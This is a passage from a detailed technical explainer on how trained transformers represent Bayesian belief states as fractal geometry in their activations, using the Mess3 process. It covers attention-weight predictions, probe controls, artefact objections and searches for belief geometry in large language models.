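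This can fail below 1/6. At x ≈ 0.152, where ζ + ζ² + ζ³ = 1, the strings 0001 and 1110 lead to exactly the same constrained belief. With α = 0.6, the full belief after 0001 is about (0.408, 0.444, 0.148), and after 1110 the first two probabilities are swapped. The latest symbols differ, so an MLP that also receives the latest symbol could still tell the two cases apart. But if a 2 follows each string, the latest symbols match too, while the full beliefs still differ by about 0.013 in the probability of state 0, so no MLP can recover the difference from the constrained belief and the latest symbol alone.

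At x = 0.15, no two strings of equal length give the same constrained belief, but some come close. The constrained beliefs after 0001 and 1110 differ by less than 0.008 in every probability, while the full beliefs differ by 0.029 in the probability of state 0. An MLP would have to magnify small differences to tell such strings apart.

### The predicted attention weights

Piotrowski and colleagues turned the constrained update into predictions about a network's internal quantities. They assumed that some linear map takes the activation vectors after attention to the deviations u. A symbol n steps back must then contribute ζ^n v_z in total. The value vector at a given position is the same for all later positions that use it, so the weight has to supply the decay:

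A_{d+1,s} = ζA_{d,s} for d > s

Each step further away therefore multiplies a symbol's weight by ζ, whatever the symbols are. Under the linear map, the value vector at position s must be

(ζ / A_{s+1,s}) v_{z_s}

so value vectors for the same symbol are parallel, and a position with larger weights has a shorter value vector. The network can supply the latest symbol's correction partly through attention and partly through the activation vector that was already there, so the theory leaves the weight on the latest symbol free.

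The preprint does not give an explicit pattern that also satisfies the softmax's requirement that the weights sum to 1. One follows from rewriting the recursion as a moving average:

u_new = (1 − ζ)(v_z/(3x)) + ζu_old

Give the latest symbol the weight 3x and a symbol n steps back the weight 3xζ^n, except for the first symbol in the string, which gets whatever is left. For a string of four symbols at x = 0.15, the weights from latest to first are

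0.450, 0.248, 0.136 and 0.166.

The value vectors are then the corners v_z/(3x) of the triangle, except at the first position, where the value vector is v_z. In this solution, u comes entirely from the head, and the original activation vectors contribute nothing. A softmax can produce these weights exactly. The second position's score must be about 0.20 below the first's, and each later position's score must exceed the previous one's by log(1/ζ), which is about 0.60 here.

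This solution also explains an irregularity that Piotrowski and colleagues report but do not derive. In their network, the second position gave the first a much larger weight than later positions gave their immediate predecessors, and the first value vector was shorter. In the moving average, this weight is ζ for the first pair and 3xζ for all others, so the first pair's weight is 1/(3x) times as large, or 2.2 times at x = 0.15. It is larger because the first symbol has no earlier symbols to share the weight with.

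Mess3 is an especially easy case because T shrinks every deviation by the same factor. In general, T has several eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies particular patterns of deviation. If T is diagonalisable, each correction splits into one part per eigenvalue λ, and that part is multiplied by λ^n after n steps. One head has only one weight for each pair of positions, so it cannot reproduce two different rates of decay. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that several heads can each handle some of the eigenvalues.

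### Why a negative ζ needs two heads

If x is above 1/3, ζ is negative, so evidence for a state becomes evidence against it one step later. For example, at x = 1/2 and α = 0.6, observing a single 0 gives state 0 a probability of 0.6. With no further observations, that probability changes to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.3, approaching 1/3.

A symbol's contribution must therefore change sign at every step. A single head cannot do this, because the symbol's value vector is the same for all later positions and its attention weight is never negative, so a contribution with the right sign one step later has the wrong sign two steps later.

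Piotrowski and colleagues show that two heads with opposite value vectors solve the problem. In the simplest version, the first head gives weight only to symbols an even number of steps back, and the second only to those an odd number of steps back. Within each head, the weight falls by the factor ζ² every two steps:

A_{d+2,s} = ζ²A_{d,s} for d > s

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so real heads cannot completely ignore every second symbol. This does not matter, because only the difference between the two heads' contributions has to alternate, and any weight they share cancels out. As the theory predicts, the networks that Piotrowski and colleagues trained at x = 1/2 formed the right geometry with two heads but not with one.

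When ζ is negative, the recursion u_new = ζu_old + v_z still holds, but each map also turns the figure upside down, as in the full update. For x between 1/3 and 1/2, the three copies are separate. At x = 1/2, each copy is half the size of the whole and the copies touch at single points, so the dimension is again 1.585. The figure is not the ordinary Sierpinski triangle, however.

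## What trained transformers show

To test the constrained update, Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to predict Mess3's next symbol, one for each combination of α and x. Each network had 64-entry activation vectors, one or two attention heads, and an MLP with 256 hidden units, and was trained on about 15 million symbols. The researchers then ran all 88,572 strings of up to ten symbols through each network and recorded the activations after attention and again after the MLP.

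They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The method uses no information about beliefs, although they rotated some of the plots slightly to line them up with the predicted directions.

### After attention

At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weight on a symbol fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step further back, and it hardly depended on the symbols in the string. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each symbol, pointing toward the corners of a triangle. Their weighted sums formed a fractal that matched the constrained prediction and looked clearly different from the full belief set.

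The decay rate helps distinguish the constrained update from the linear estimate of the hidden state with the smallest mean squared error. The constrained update treats each symbol as if it were the only one, so it double-counts any information the symbols share. The linear estimate avoids this by discounting old symbols faster, multiplying their weight by about 0.47 per step at this setting. The network's factor was close to 0.55, perhaps because the sum does not have to be accurate by itself when the MLP can still correct it.

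The match was best for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually got worse outside that range. Double counting may be part of the reason. When α is near 1/3, each symbol carries little information and two symbols rarely carry the same information, so the constrained update is close to the best possible sum. At α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the best linear estimate multiplies old contributions by about 0.49 per step, while the constrained update multiplies them by 0.85. The research organisation Simplex, where two of the paper's authors work, says the theory fits the activations after attention well, "though not perfectly", and that it has some leads on what causes the deviations.

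The table shows how much of the activations' variance the leading components capture.

| x | α | After attention: first two | After attention: first three | After the MLP: first two | After the MLP: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 89% | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85% | 92% | 86% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 80% | 89% | 71% | 89% |

A figure in a triangle needs only two dimensions. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first two components after attention explain nearly equal shares of the variance, 46% and 42%, as expected for a figure that is symmetric in the three symbols. After the MLP, the first three explain 49%, 27% and 21%, so a two-dimensional plot of the final activations omits almost a quarter of the variance.

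A high percentage of explained variance does not guarantee a good match either. At α = 0.2 and x = 0.15, a single direction accounts for 96% of the variance after the MLP. The belief set spreads equally in both directions of its plane, so most of that variance probably comes from something other than the belief.

The theory also predicts how much of the latest symbol's correction is already present in the activation vector before attention. Piotrowski and colleagues found that these vectors were short and parallel to the value vectors, as predicted. At the first two positions, however, they pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the team could not explain why.

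The error may be less serious than a reversed sign suggests. In the moving-average solution from the previous section, these vectors are exactly zero, so their predicted length is a small difference between two larger numbers. At the first position, for example, the prediction is the symbol's correction multiplied by

1 − ζ/A_{2,1}

which is positive if the attention weight A_{2,1} is above 0.55 and negative if it is below. A small departure from the theory can therefore reverse the sign. The later positions are not affected, because the first two symbols reach them only through the value vectors.

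### One head or two

At x = 0.5, where ζ is negative, a network with one head learned only an incomplete version of the belief set and made worse predictions. A network with two heads learned a set that closely resembled the true one. The two heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions, and the difference between their contributions alternated in sign with distance, as the theory requires.

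This result is stronger evidence for the theory than a resemblance between two plots, because the theory predicted in advance which networks would fail, using a single number that depends only on the transition matrix. Piotrowski and colleagues also compared networks with different numbers of heads and layers, and found that one layer with two heads was enough to predict well at every setting they tried.

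### How the MLP bends the figure

The MLP has to turn the constrained belief at each position into the full one. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, this means pulling in the corners of the constrained figure and correcting the beliefs for strings such as 0001, where the constrained update makes the wrong state the most likely. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this transformation as a continuous warping that stretches some regions, compresses others and preserves the figure's topology. They leave an exact description of it to future work.

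Such a correction can be exact only if any two histories that produce the same activation vector also lead to the same belief. This holds when x is between 1/6 and 1/3, because the constrained copies are then separate.

At x = 0.15, an MLP that receives only the two coordinates of the constrained belief cannot map it exactly to the full belief in the limit of infinitely long histories. The copies that make up the constrained set overlap, while those in the full set only touch. Some constrained beliefs therefore belong both to a history that ends in 0 and to one that ends in 1, and the MLP would have to send one point to two different places. The map also cannot be a smooth, reversible warping of the plane, because that would preserve the set's dimension, and the constrained set has dimension 1.838 while the full set's should be below 1.585. The topology therefore cannot survive exactly, even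 if it appears to in a plot.

A real network's activation vector has 64 entries, which can also encode the position and the latest symbol. The third component after attention, which accounts for about 10% of the variance, could carry some of this information. The strings are also finite, and no two strings of equal length have exactly the same constrained belief at this setting.

The latest symbol distinguishes 0001 from 1110, the close pair from the previous section, but not 00012 from 11102. However, the extra 2 brings the true beliefs closer together, reducing the difference in the probability of state 0 from 0.029 to 0.011. Each further symbol that the network stores separately confines the ambiguity to beliefs that are closer together.

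This ambiguity barely affects prediction. If a network could not tell 0001 from 1110 at all and used the average of their two beliefs, its loss on the next symbol would rise by only about 0.00005 bits. At this setting, overlap prevents an exact correction in principle, but fixing the error would also barely reduce the training loss.

### What more layers add

The July 2025 version of the paper extends the analysis to networks with several layers. Piotrowski and colleagues report that the first attention layer in these networks again performs constrained updates, and later layers refine the result.

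The weak-symbol expansion from the previous section suggests how this refinement could work. The missing evidence from a pair of symbols is the product of the earlier symbol's decayed contribution and the later symbol's correction. Both are available at the later symbol's position, so the first MLP can compute the product there. A second attention layer can then carry it forward with the same decaying weights. A third layer could add the evidence from triples in the same way.

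For Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.467, adding the pairs reduces the largest error after 0001 from 0.021 to 0.010. At α = 0.6, longer combinations matter more, and adding only the pairs can make some beliefs less accurate.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) constructs a transformer that approximates t successive belief updates with a number of layers that grows only as log t, instead of adding one order of evidence per layer. This is possible because the updates are matrix products, which can be grouped into pairs, then fours, then eights. For Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, where symbols more than sixteen steps back hardly matter, four rounds of doubling would be enough. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them.

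An experiment in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* shows that attention in late layers can matter most on long strings. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and the network received the model's matrices at the start. The error was the difference between the network's uncertainty and the exact observer's. The table compares a nine-layer transformer with a variant without attention in its top two layers.

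| Observed symbols | Error with all attention layers, in bits | Error without the top two, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Both networks do well at the training length. On sequences of 50 symbols, the variant fails almost completely, judged against the maximum uncertainty of 2.32 bits for a five-symbol alphabet.

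A transformer can also spread the belief set over several layers. For the Random-Random-XOR process, where the constrained update is useless, Shai, Marzen and colleagues recovered the beliefs only by combining the activations from all layers. Some of that process's beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol, so the last layer does not need to distinguish them.

### Recurrent and state-space networks

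A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps an internal state, so it could in principle apply the full update without first forming a constrained figure. LSTMs are a common type of recurrent network. Mamba is a state-space model, which also carries a state forward, but each input controls how the state changes.

On the task with a new hidden Markov model for each sequence, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* reports an average error of 0.024 bits for Mamba, 0.049 for a transformer and 0.411 for an LSTM. The LSTM did no better than a network with neither attention nor recurrence, which had an error of 0.40 bits. The paper concludes that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot carry a belief forward as the hidden state changes.

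This conclusion seems too strong. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on a process that combined five changing hidden states. They could recover the beliefs about all five from the activations with a linear map. The matrices of that process never changed, so training could build them into the weights. The failed LSTM had to read new matrices from each input and apply them, which is harder than updating a belief with known matrices.

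Mamba's lead over the transformer is also doubtful. The transformer in the comparison had 2.7 million parameters. The one in the table above was nearly the same size, at 2.68 million, but its error at the training length was about 650 times smaller. Tuning evidently mattered much more than the choice of architecture.

Mamba's final activations formed five clusters according to which state was most likely, and the observer's uncertainty varied within each cluster. The paper takes this as a sign that Mamba discovered the corners of the simplex. The plot could not have shown a fractal belief set, because it pools sequences that each came from a different hidden Markov model with its own belief set.

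### Several processes at once

Shai and colleagues used a process with five independent parts, three of them copies of Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 and two of them copies of Bloch Walk. A single quantum bit of memory can generate Bloch Walk, but no finite hidden Markov model can. Beliefs about its state lie in a disc instead of a triangle. At each step, the five parts' symbols together determined one of 432 visible symbols, and nothing in the data indicated that the visible symbols had parts.

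An observer could store one joint belief about all five parts, which varies in 242 dimensions, or a separate belief about each part, which varies in two dimensions, for a total of ten. When the parts are independent, the joint belief is the product of the separate ones, so both representations contain the same information.

A four-layer transformer learned the separate form. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas the joint form would need 135. A network with 480-entry activation vectors, which had room for the joint form, gave a similar result. Each part occupied roughly its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others, and projecting the activations onto the plane of a Mess3 part gave the familiar fractal. The separation was already present in the vectors for the individual symbols, before any attention was applied.

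The separate form changes the shape of the belief set but not its dimension. In the joint simplex, the possible beliefs lie on a curved ten-dimensional surface, which the separate form flattens smoothly and reversibly. The information dimensions of independent parts add, so the three copies of Mess3 contribute about 1.35 each in either form.

A symbol's influence does not fade at the same rate in all five parts. In the constrained update, its contribution is multiplied at each step by 0.55 for Mess3 but by 0.1 for Bloch Walk at the chosen setting. One head in the first layer could not produce both rates, by the argument in the previous section, but the transformer had three heads in each layer.

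Shai and colleagues then replaced a fraction ε of the visible symbols with random ones. This links the beliefs about the parts, because a symbol that is very surprising for one part was probably random and so carries little information about the other parts either. Keeping a separate belief for each part now loses information. The activations nevertheless shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only then slowly expanded. With ε up to 0.05, they stayed close to the form that keeps the beliefs separate, while at 0.1 and above they used noticeably more dimensions. The network thus began with an approximation that ignores interactions between parts, much as the constrained update ignores interactions between symbols.

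Recurrent networks also tended toward the separate form, but less strongly. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in a simple recurrent network with 32-entry activation vectors, and about 16 did in one with 64-entry vectors.

In other experiments, researchers at Simplex trained networks on processes that need infinitely many states in a classical model but only a small memory in a quantum or more general one. The networks represented the beliefs of the smaller model, so the belief set in a trained network does not have to lie in a simplex.

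### Where the fractal stops

A network can reproduce the fractal only down to some smallest scale, which depends partly on the length of the input. Ten symbols give at most 3^10, or 59,049, different points. At x = 0.15, the copies of the figure that correspond to ten known symbols are about 0.25% (0.55^10) as wide as the whole figure. Finer detail would require longer inputs.

Rounding also limits how long a symbol's contribution lasts. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so at x = 0.15 the contribution is lost after about 28 steps. The 16-bit format that many large networks use has only eight significant binary digits, so the contribution is lost after about ten steps.

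In practice, training is likely to impose a coarser limit than either. By Marzen and Crutchfield's rule, 15 million symbols are too few to detect differences in loss below about 0.0003 bits. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an observer who remembers only the last three symbols already comes within 0.0002 bits of perfect prediction. The trained networks probably show finer detail because they apply the same decaying weights to every string, not because training could measure the effects of long histories one by one.

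More training sharpens the fractal for a time. Farrugia-Roberts trained sixteen four-layer transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, on ten-symbol strings from Mess3 with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. Each network trained for 10 million steps, or 6.4 billion symbols, over 400 times as many as in the one-layer experiments. The error in reading the beliefs off the final activations fell steadily, roughly as a power of the number of steps.

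One network continued to 100 million steps. Its error stopped falling, rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot represent the exact beliefs and instead approaches the nearby figure that training favours. If δ is the difference between that figure and the exact one, and g the remaining difference between the network's activations and the figure they approach, the squared error is

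|g|² − 2g·δ + |δ|²

Early in training |g|² dominates the error, which falls as g shrinks. At the end only |δ|² is left. In between, the network can pass close to the exact beliefs as it approaches the other figure, which produces the dip in the error.

Farrugia-Roberts derived this formula after the error had turned upward but before it levelled off, so the formula correctly predicted the levelling off. However, the evidence comes from a single long run, and a simple version in which g keeps a constant angle to δ does not fit the measured curve. If the explanation is right, more training alone would not keep recovering finer detail, and δ would set the smallest scale at which the network's figure is accurate.

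## Whether a fractal in activations shows Bayesian updating

A network can contain a fractal without applying Bayes' rule. It needs only a small alphabet, a separate map for each symbol, and a memory in which old symbols fade. Researchers found such fractals in DNA and in untrained networks decades before anyone looked for belief states in a transformer.

### Fractals in DNA and untrained networks

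In 1990 H. Joel Jeffrey applied the chaos game to DNA, assigning the letters A, C, G and T to the corners of a square and moving a point halfway toward the corner of each successive letter. A random sequence would fill the square evenly, because four half-size copies of a square cover it. Human DNA produced a nested pattern of sparse patches, because the letter pair CG is rare in it. The pair always puts the point in the same sixteenth of the square, so that patch is nearly empty, and so are its smaller copies at every scale. If CG never occurred, the points would lie on a fractal of dimension log(2 + √3)/log 2, or about 1.90.

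The plot records recent letters, and the holes show which combinations are rare. The procedure does not estimate a hidden state. Nick Goldman showed in 1993 that the frequencies of single letters, pairs and triples were enough to explain the patterns.

The same issue arose with recurrent networks. In the late 1980s, David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland trained one to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small set of rules that psychologists use to study learning. The network's internal states formed clusters that matched the states of the grammar, which the team attributed to training. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) fed every Reber string of up to eight letters to an untrained network with two state units and random weights. Its states still clustered according to the last two letters. Those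 letters determine the state of the Reber grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar automatically.

Kolen's explanation was that a recurrent network with a finite alphabet is an iterated function system. If its maps shrink the state space, each state has an address made of recent letters, as beliefs do. On this account, training mostly has to adjust how the output layer maps the clusters to outputs. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen also warned that methods for extracting a finite-state machine from a network's states can return machines that the network does not implement.

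Networks usually start training with small weights, which make every map a contraction. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that the clusters in such networks are already useful for prediction because they group histories with the same recent symbols. According to a later overview by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, predictors extracted from untrained networks can compete with efficient models that remember a variable number of recent symbols.

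In 2003 Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, bounded the fractal dimension of the states. If the number of permitted strings grows by a factor ρ with each symbol, and every map shrinks distances at least by a factor r, the dimension is at most

log ρ / log(1/r)

For example, with four symbols in any order and a contraction factor of r = 0.1, the dimension is at most 0.60. In tests on random networks with five state units, each driven by 10,000 random symbols, the measured dimensions fell between the theory's upper and lower bounds. The formula divides entropy by contraction, as the one for belief sets does, so even a correct prediction of the dimension would not be specific to Bayesian updating.

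### What a weighted sum of symbols can reproduce

Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs by using least squares to fit a linear probe, a linear map from activations to beliefs. They used Mess3 with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. To judge how surprising a good fit is, one can check how well the same method does with only a table of past symbols in place of the network's activations.

At this setting, the best weighted sum of past symbols captures about 97% of the variance in the exact beliefs, and at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15 it captures about 99%. A high percentage of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a network has computed anything beyond a weighted sum of past symbols in which older symbols count less.

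The weighted sum also produces a fractal. Old contributions are multiplied by about 0.49 at each step, so this is almost exactly the chaos game for the Sierpinski triangle, with very narrow gaps between the copies. In the true belief set at this setting, the copies are bent and overlap near their tips. The two figures are easy to tell apart by eye even though the fit is 97%, so the plot is a better test than the percentage.

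Several features of the beliefs can separate them from a generic fading memory:

- **Position.** Each history must lead to the right point, with a much smaller error than a weighted sum of symbols would leave.
- **Dependence on α.** At x = 0.15, the exact copies overlap at α = 0.4, touch at α = 0.6 and are separate at α = 0.85. In the constrained update, α changes only the size of the figure, and the copies overlap at all three values.
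- **Bending.** Dividing by the probability of the symbol shifts midpoints. A weighted sum of symbols preserves them, and so does a linear probe, so the probe cannot add the bending itself.
- **Later symbols.** Some beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the ones after it. A Bayesian observer keeps them apart.

The Random-Random-XOR process gives a simple example of the last feature. The second symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But the second and third symbols are always equal if the first bit was 0 and always differ if it was 1. A network that stored only its next-symbol forecast would put both cases at the same point.

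The fractal that Piotrowski and colleagues found after attention fails the tests of α and bending, although it came from a network trained to predict well.

### The controls of Shai and colleagues

The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, activation vectors of 64 entries, and an input of ten symbols. Shai and colleagues recorded its activations for all possible inputs and fitted the probe to the final layer. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or 0.0003 when they used the activations after the final normalisation step.

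The table lists their controls.

| Control | Result | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the probe at several points during training | The fractal appeared gradually, and the error fell along with the prediction loss | That the architecture or the random starting weights produce the detailed figure |
| Fit the probe on 20% of the inputs and test it on the other 80%, 1,000 times | The fractal remained, with a similar error | That the probe only memorised its targets |
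| Shuffle which belief belongs to which input, 1,000 times | All points collapsed to the centre of the triangle | That a probe can draw a fractal from any cloud of activations |
| Compare distances between beliefs in Random-Random-XOR | R² of 0.95 with true belief distances, 0.31 with next-symbol distances | That the network stores only its next-symbol forecast |

The shuffled control addresses the concern that a flexible probe could fit any target shape. The shuffled targets still form the same fractal, but they are unrelated to the inputs, so the probe can do no better than predict the average belief every time. However, a record of recent symbols would also pass this control, because shuffling destroys every connection between history and target, including non-Bayesian ones.

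Cross-validation has a similar limit. The probe has only 195 coefficients, so it could hardly have memorised tens of thousands of inputs. Most of the held-out strings also differ from a fitted string only in an early symbol and lead to almost the same belief.

The size of the error is more informative. When strings are weighted by their probability, the best weighted sums of past symbols would leave a mean squared error of about 0.004 per state, roughly ten times the error from the network's activations. The activations therefore contain the kind of nonlinear combinations of symbols that Bayes' rule requires, and the checkpoints show that the fit improved during training.

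Random-Random-XOR is the harder test for a generic memory, because a weighted sum of past symbols carries almost no information about the next one. The probe's error again fell as the network's predictions improved, so a fading memory alone is an unlikely explanation. A comparison with a random network of the same size would have tested this more directly.

None of these controls tests how the network gets from one belief to the next. Shai and colleagues say they established that the network represents the beliefs, but did not test whether a circuit in it performs Bayesian updates. They also mention a transformer for Random-Random-XOR whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves the task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear encoding.

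### An untrained transformer as the baseline

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares trained transformers with untrained ones. The data came from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols, in three versions that differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the state. For each version, X trained five two-layer transformers and fitted a linear probe to predict the exact beliefs from their activations. X then fitted the same kind of probe to untrained transformers and to a list of the last four symbols.

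The table shows the average divergence between the decoded and exact beliefs, where lower is better.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probe on the trained networks explained 78% to 93% of the variance in the beliefs, but the other two columns show that training added no reliable advantage and that the list of symbols did best in every version.

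This does not overturn the earlier result, because these networks had hardly trained. Each trained on 1,200 strings in batches of 256 for at most 30 passes, or about 150 weight updates. Training stopped as soon as the loss came within 0.02 nats of the best possible. The Mess3 transformer trained for a million epochs and reached a much closer fit. The experiment does show that a linear probe can recover beliefs from a network that never learned them, so future studies need this baseline.

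X also intervened on the activations. Replacing the activation at one position with the average for a chosen hidden state should make the network predict that state's symbols. In the version where symbols reveal the state most clearly, this reduced the divergence between the network's prediction and the state's true symbol distribution from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. In the version where symbols barely reveal the state, the choice of state no longer mattered. The network thus uses these activations for its output, at least when symbols are clear. A test for Bayesian updating would also need to change the belief at one point and check whether the predictions after the next symbols change as Bayes' rule requires.

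### Was the fractal an artefact?

When Shai presented the Mess3 result on the forum LessWrong in 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth told readers to moderate their excitement. He suspected that the fractal was largely an artefact of the visualisation. His best guess was that the probe produced probability distributions and a later plotting step made smooth sets of them look fractal. He agreed to reconsider if a linear projection of the activations gave the picture directly.

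Shai replied that it did. The only addition was a constant offset, which turned out to be unnecessary. Wentworth withdrew the objection.

In a second objection, about the theory, Wentworth suggested that mixed-state presentations tend to look fractal whatever the process, so the fractal might be a property of the representation rather than the process. Shai answered that the beliefs of an optimal observer of Mess3 do form a fractal.

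Wentworth's objection holds for some models, such as the Sierpinski machine, where the fractal is a feature of the chosen model but not of the forecasts. It fails for Mess3 because the forecasts there also form a fractal.

Wentworth and David Lorell then wrote an explanation of the result. They described belief updating as a chaos game and concluded that the fractal is inherent in any roughly Bayesian system that tracks the hidden state. On this view, the only finding about the network is that its activations encode the probabilities linearly, since the fractal follows from that by arithmetic.

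The logic is correct, and any network that predicts Mess3 perfectly must have a fractal in its final layer, even if it looks up each forecast in a giant table. At the experiment's setting, the probability of symbol z is 0.114 + 0.659η_z. A transformer's final layer must produce the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a shared constant, as linear functions of its activations, so the activations contain the fractal, distorted by the logarithm. Training also made the probabilities themselves, and not only their logarithms, close to linear in the activations.

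The fractal is still useful as a measure of accuracy. Beliefs with different latest symbols are far apart, so the differences between them account for most of the explained variance. The fine structure depends on older symbols and contributes little. An error that is small on average can therefore blur or misplace the smaller copies, which is immediately visible in a plot. In an early attempt by Wentworth and Lorell to reproduce the figure, for example, the three copies did not overlap as they did in Shai's, and Shai later supplied the right parameters.

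### Inferring hidden variables from self-similarity

The experiment started from a known hidden Markov model and looked for beliefs about its hidden states. Wentworth and Lorell were more interested in the reverse problem, and proposed searching for self-similar sets in the activations of a network trained on real data. The symmetries of such a set would show how the network updates on each input, which might reveal the hidden variables in its model of the world. They admitted that the gap between theory and practice was large, since the fractal was noisy even in the toy model.

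In an ideal case, the figure contains a lot of information. Suppose we know the exact positions of the beliefs for a three-state model and which symbol caused each move. Each symbol moves beliefs by a projective map of the plane, which is determined by where it sends four points, no three of them on a line. Four updates on the same symbol, starting from beliefs that meet this condition, therefore determine that symbol's map everywhere. The maps and the symbol probabilities together give the labelled matrices.

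But they do so only up to a change of coordinates. Take any invertible matrix S whose rows sum to 1, and replace each T^(z) with

S⁻¹T^(z)S

and each belief η with ηS. Every forecast stays the same. Since a linear probe also determines positions only up to a linear map, the figure cannot show which points represent certainty about a hidden state. It can reveal how many dimensions the beliefs need and how they change, but the identity of the hidden variables has to come from elsewhere.

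Scale is a more practical obstacle. Mess3's belief set has only three large copies, but a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Its belief set would then have more than 50,000 large copies, most of them probably overlapping, and more than 2.5 billion copies at the next level down. Shai and colleagues still expect language to produce fractal-like activations because some of its structure recurs, but they left a precise argument and the test to future work. They also note that the full simplex for natural language would have more dimensions than the activations, so a network would have to compress it.

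Self-similarity alone would not show that a network tracks hidden variables, because Kolen's random networks also had it. Comparing the maps before and after training would at least show which part of the structure the network learned.

### Searches in language models

Most attempts so far have looked for something simpler than self-similarity. Only *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) reports a fractal-like pattern. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, representations of arithmetic tasks formed clusters by number of digits. These split into addition and subtraction, and then by the number added or subtracted. Chytas and Singh judged the pattern by eye and say that a box-counting analysis isn't feasible.

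Any data with nested categories would produce three levels of nested clusters. Their iterated function system also differs from that of belief updating, because its maps are the network's layers rather than the updates for each input symbol. In practice, they approximate the layers for each concept by repeating a single contracting map, whose attractor is one point.

*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) measured a dimension of about 7 for several models, using their next-token forecasts. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found low-dimensional structure in the last layer of a reasoning model, but does not treat its estimate as a precise fractal dimension. As with the random recurrent networks, a dimension alone does not identify what a model tracks.

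Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices instead of fractals. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B and found thirteen groups whose activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron. If the position inside the shape encodes a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the thirteen groups passed this test in at least one of two regions of the shape, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

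Three random groups are too few for a firm comparison. Even if five of the sixteen groups had passed by chance, the probability that all three random ones failed would be 29%. A position in the shape can also beat a single feature because it combines several features. The most promising group seemed to separate first-person from third-person text, and steering the model along that direction changed its output accordingly. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because nobody knows the true hidden variables of ordinary text.

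Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known variable. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction followed a hidden Markov chain on a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moving to a neighbour. This let Jerpelea compute an ideal observer's beliefs exactly. Jerpelea also trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text.

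A linear probe explained 49% of the variance in these beliefs, but it also explained 41% in a control network trained on text that used the same eight directions but could jump to any of them. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 8 percentage points could reflect knowledge of the ring. This advantage disappeared on text before the first switch, as expected if the network had learned the transition probabilities, because knowing the ring does not help there.

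Jerpelea also found that the average activations for the eight directions lay on a ring in the correct order, but noticed that fading memory could explain this. Just after a switch, the activations still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so averaging draws neighbours together. When Jerpelea used only text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two leading components. A more targeted search still found the ring. Among all 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, the true order fitted best, but it did not in either control network.
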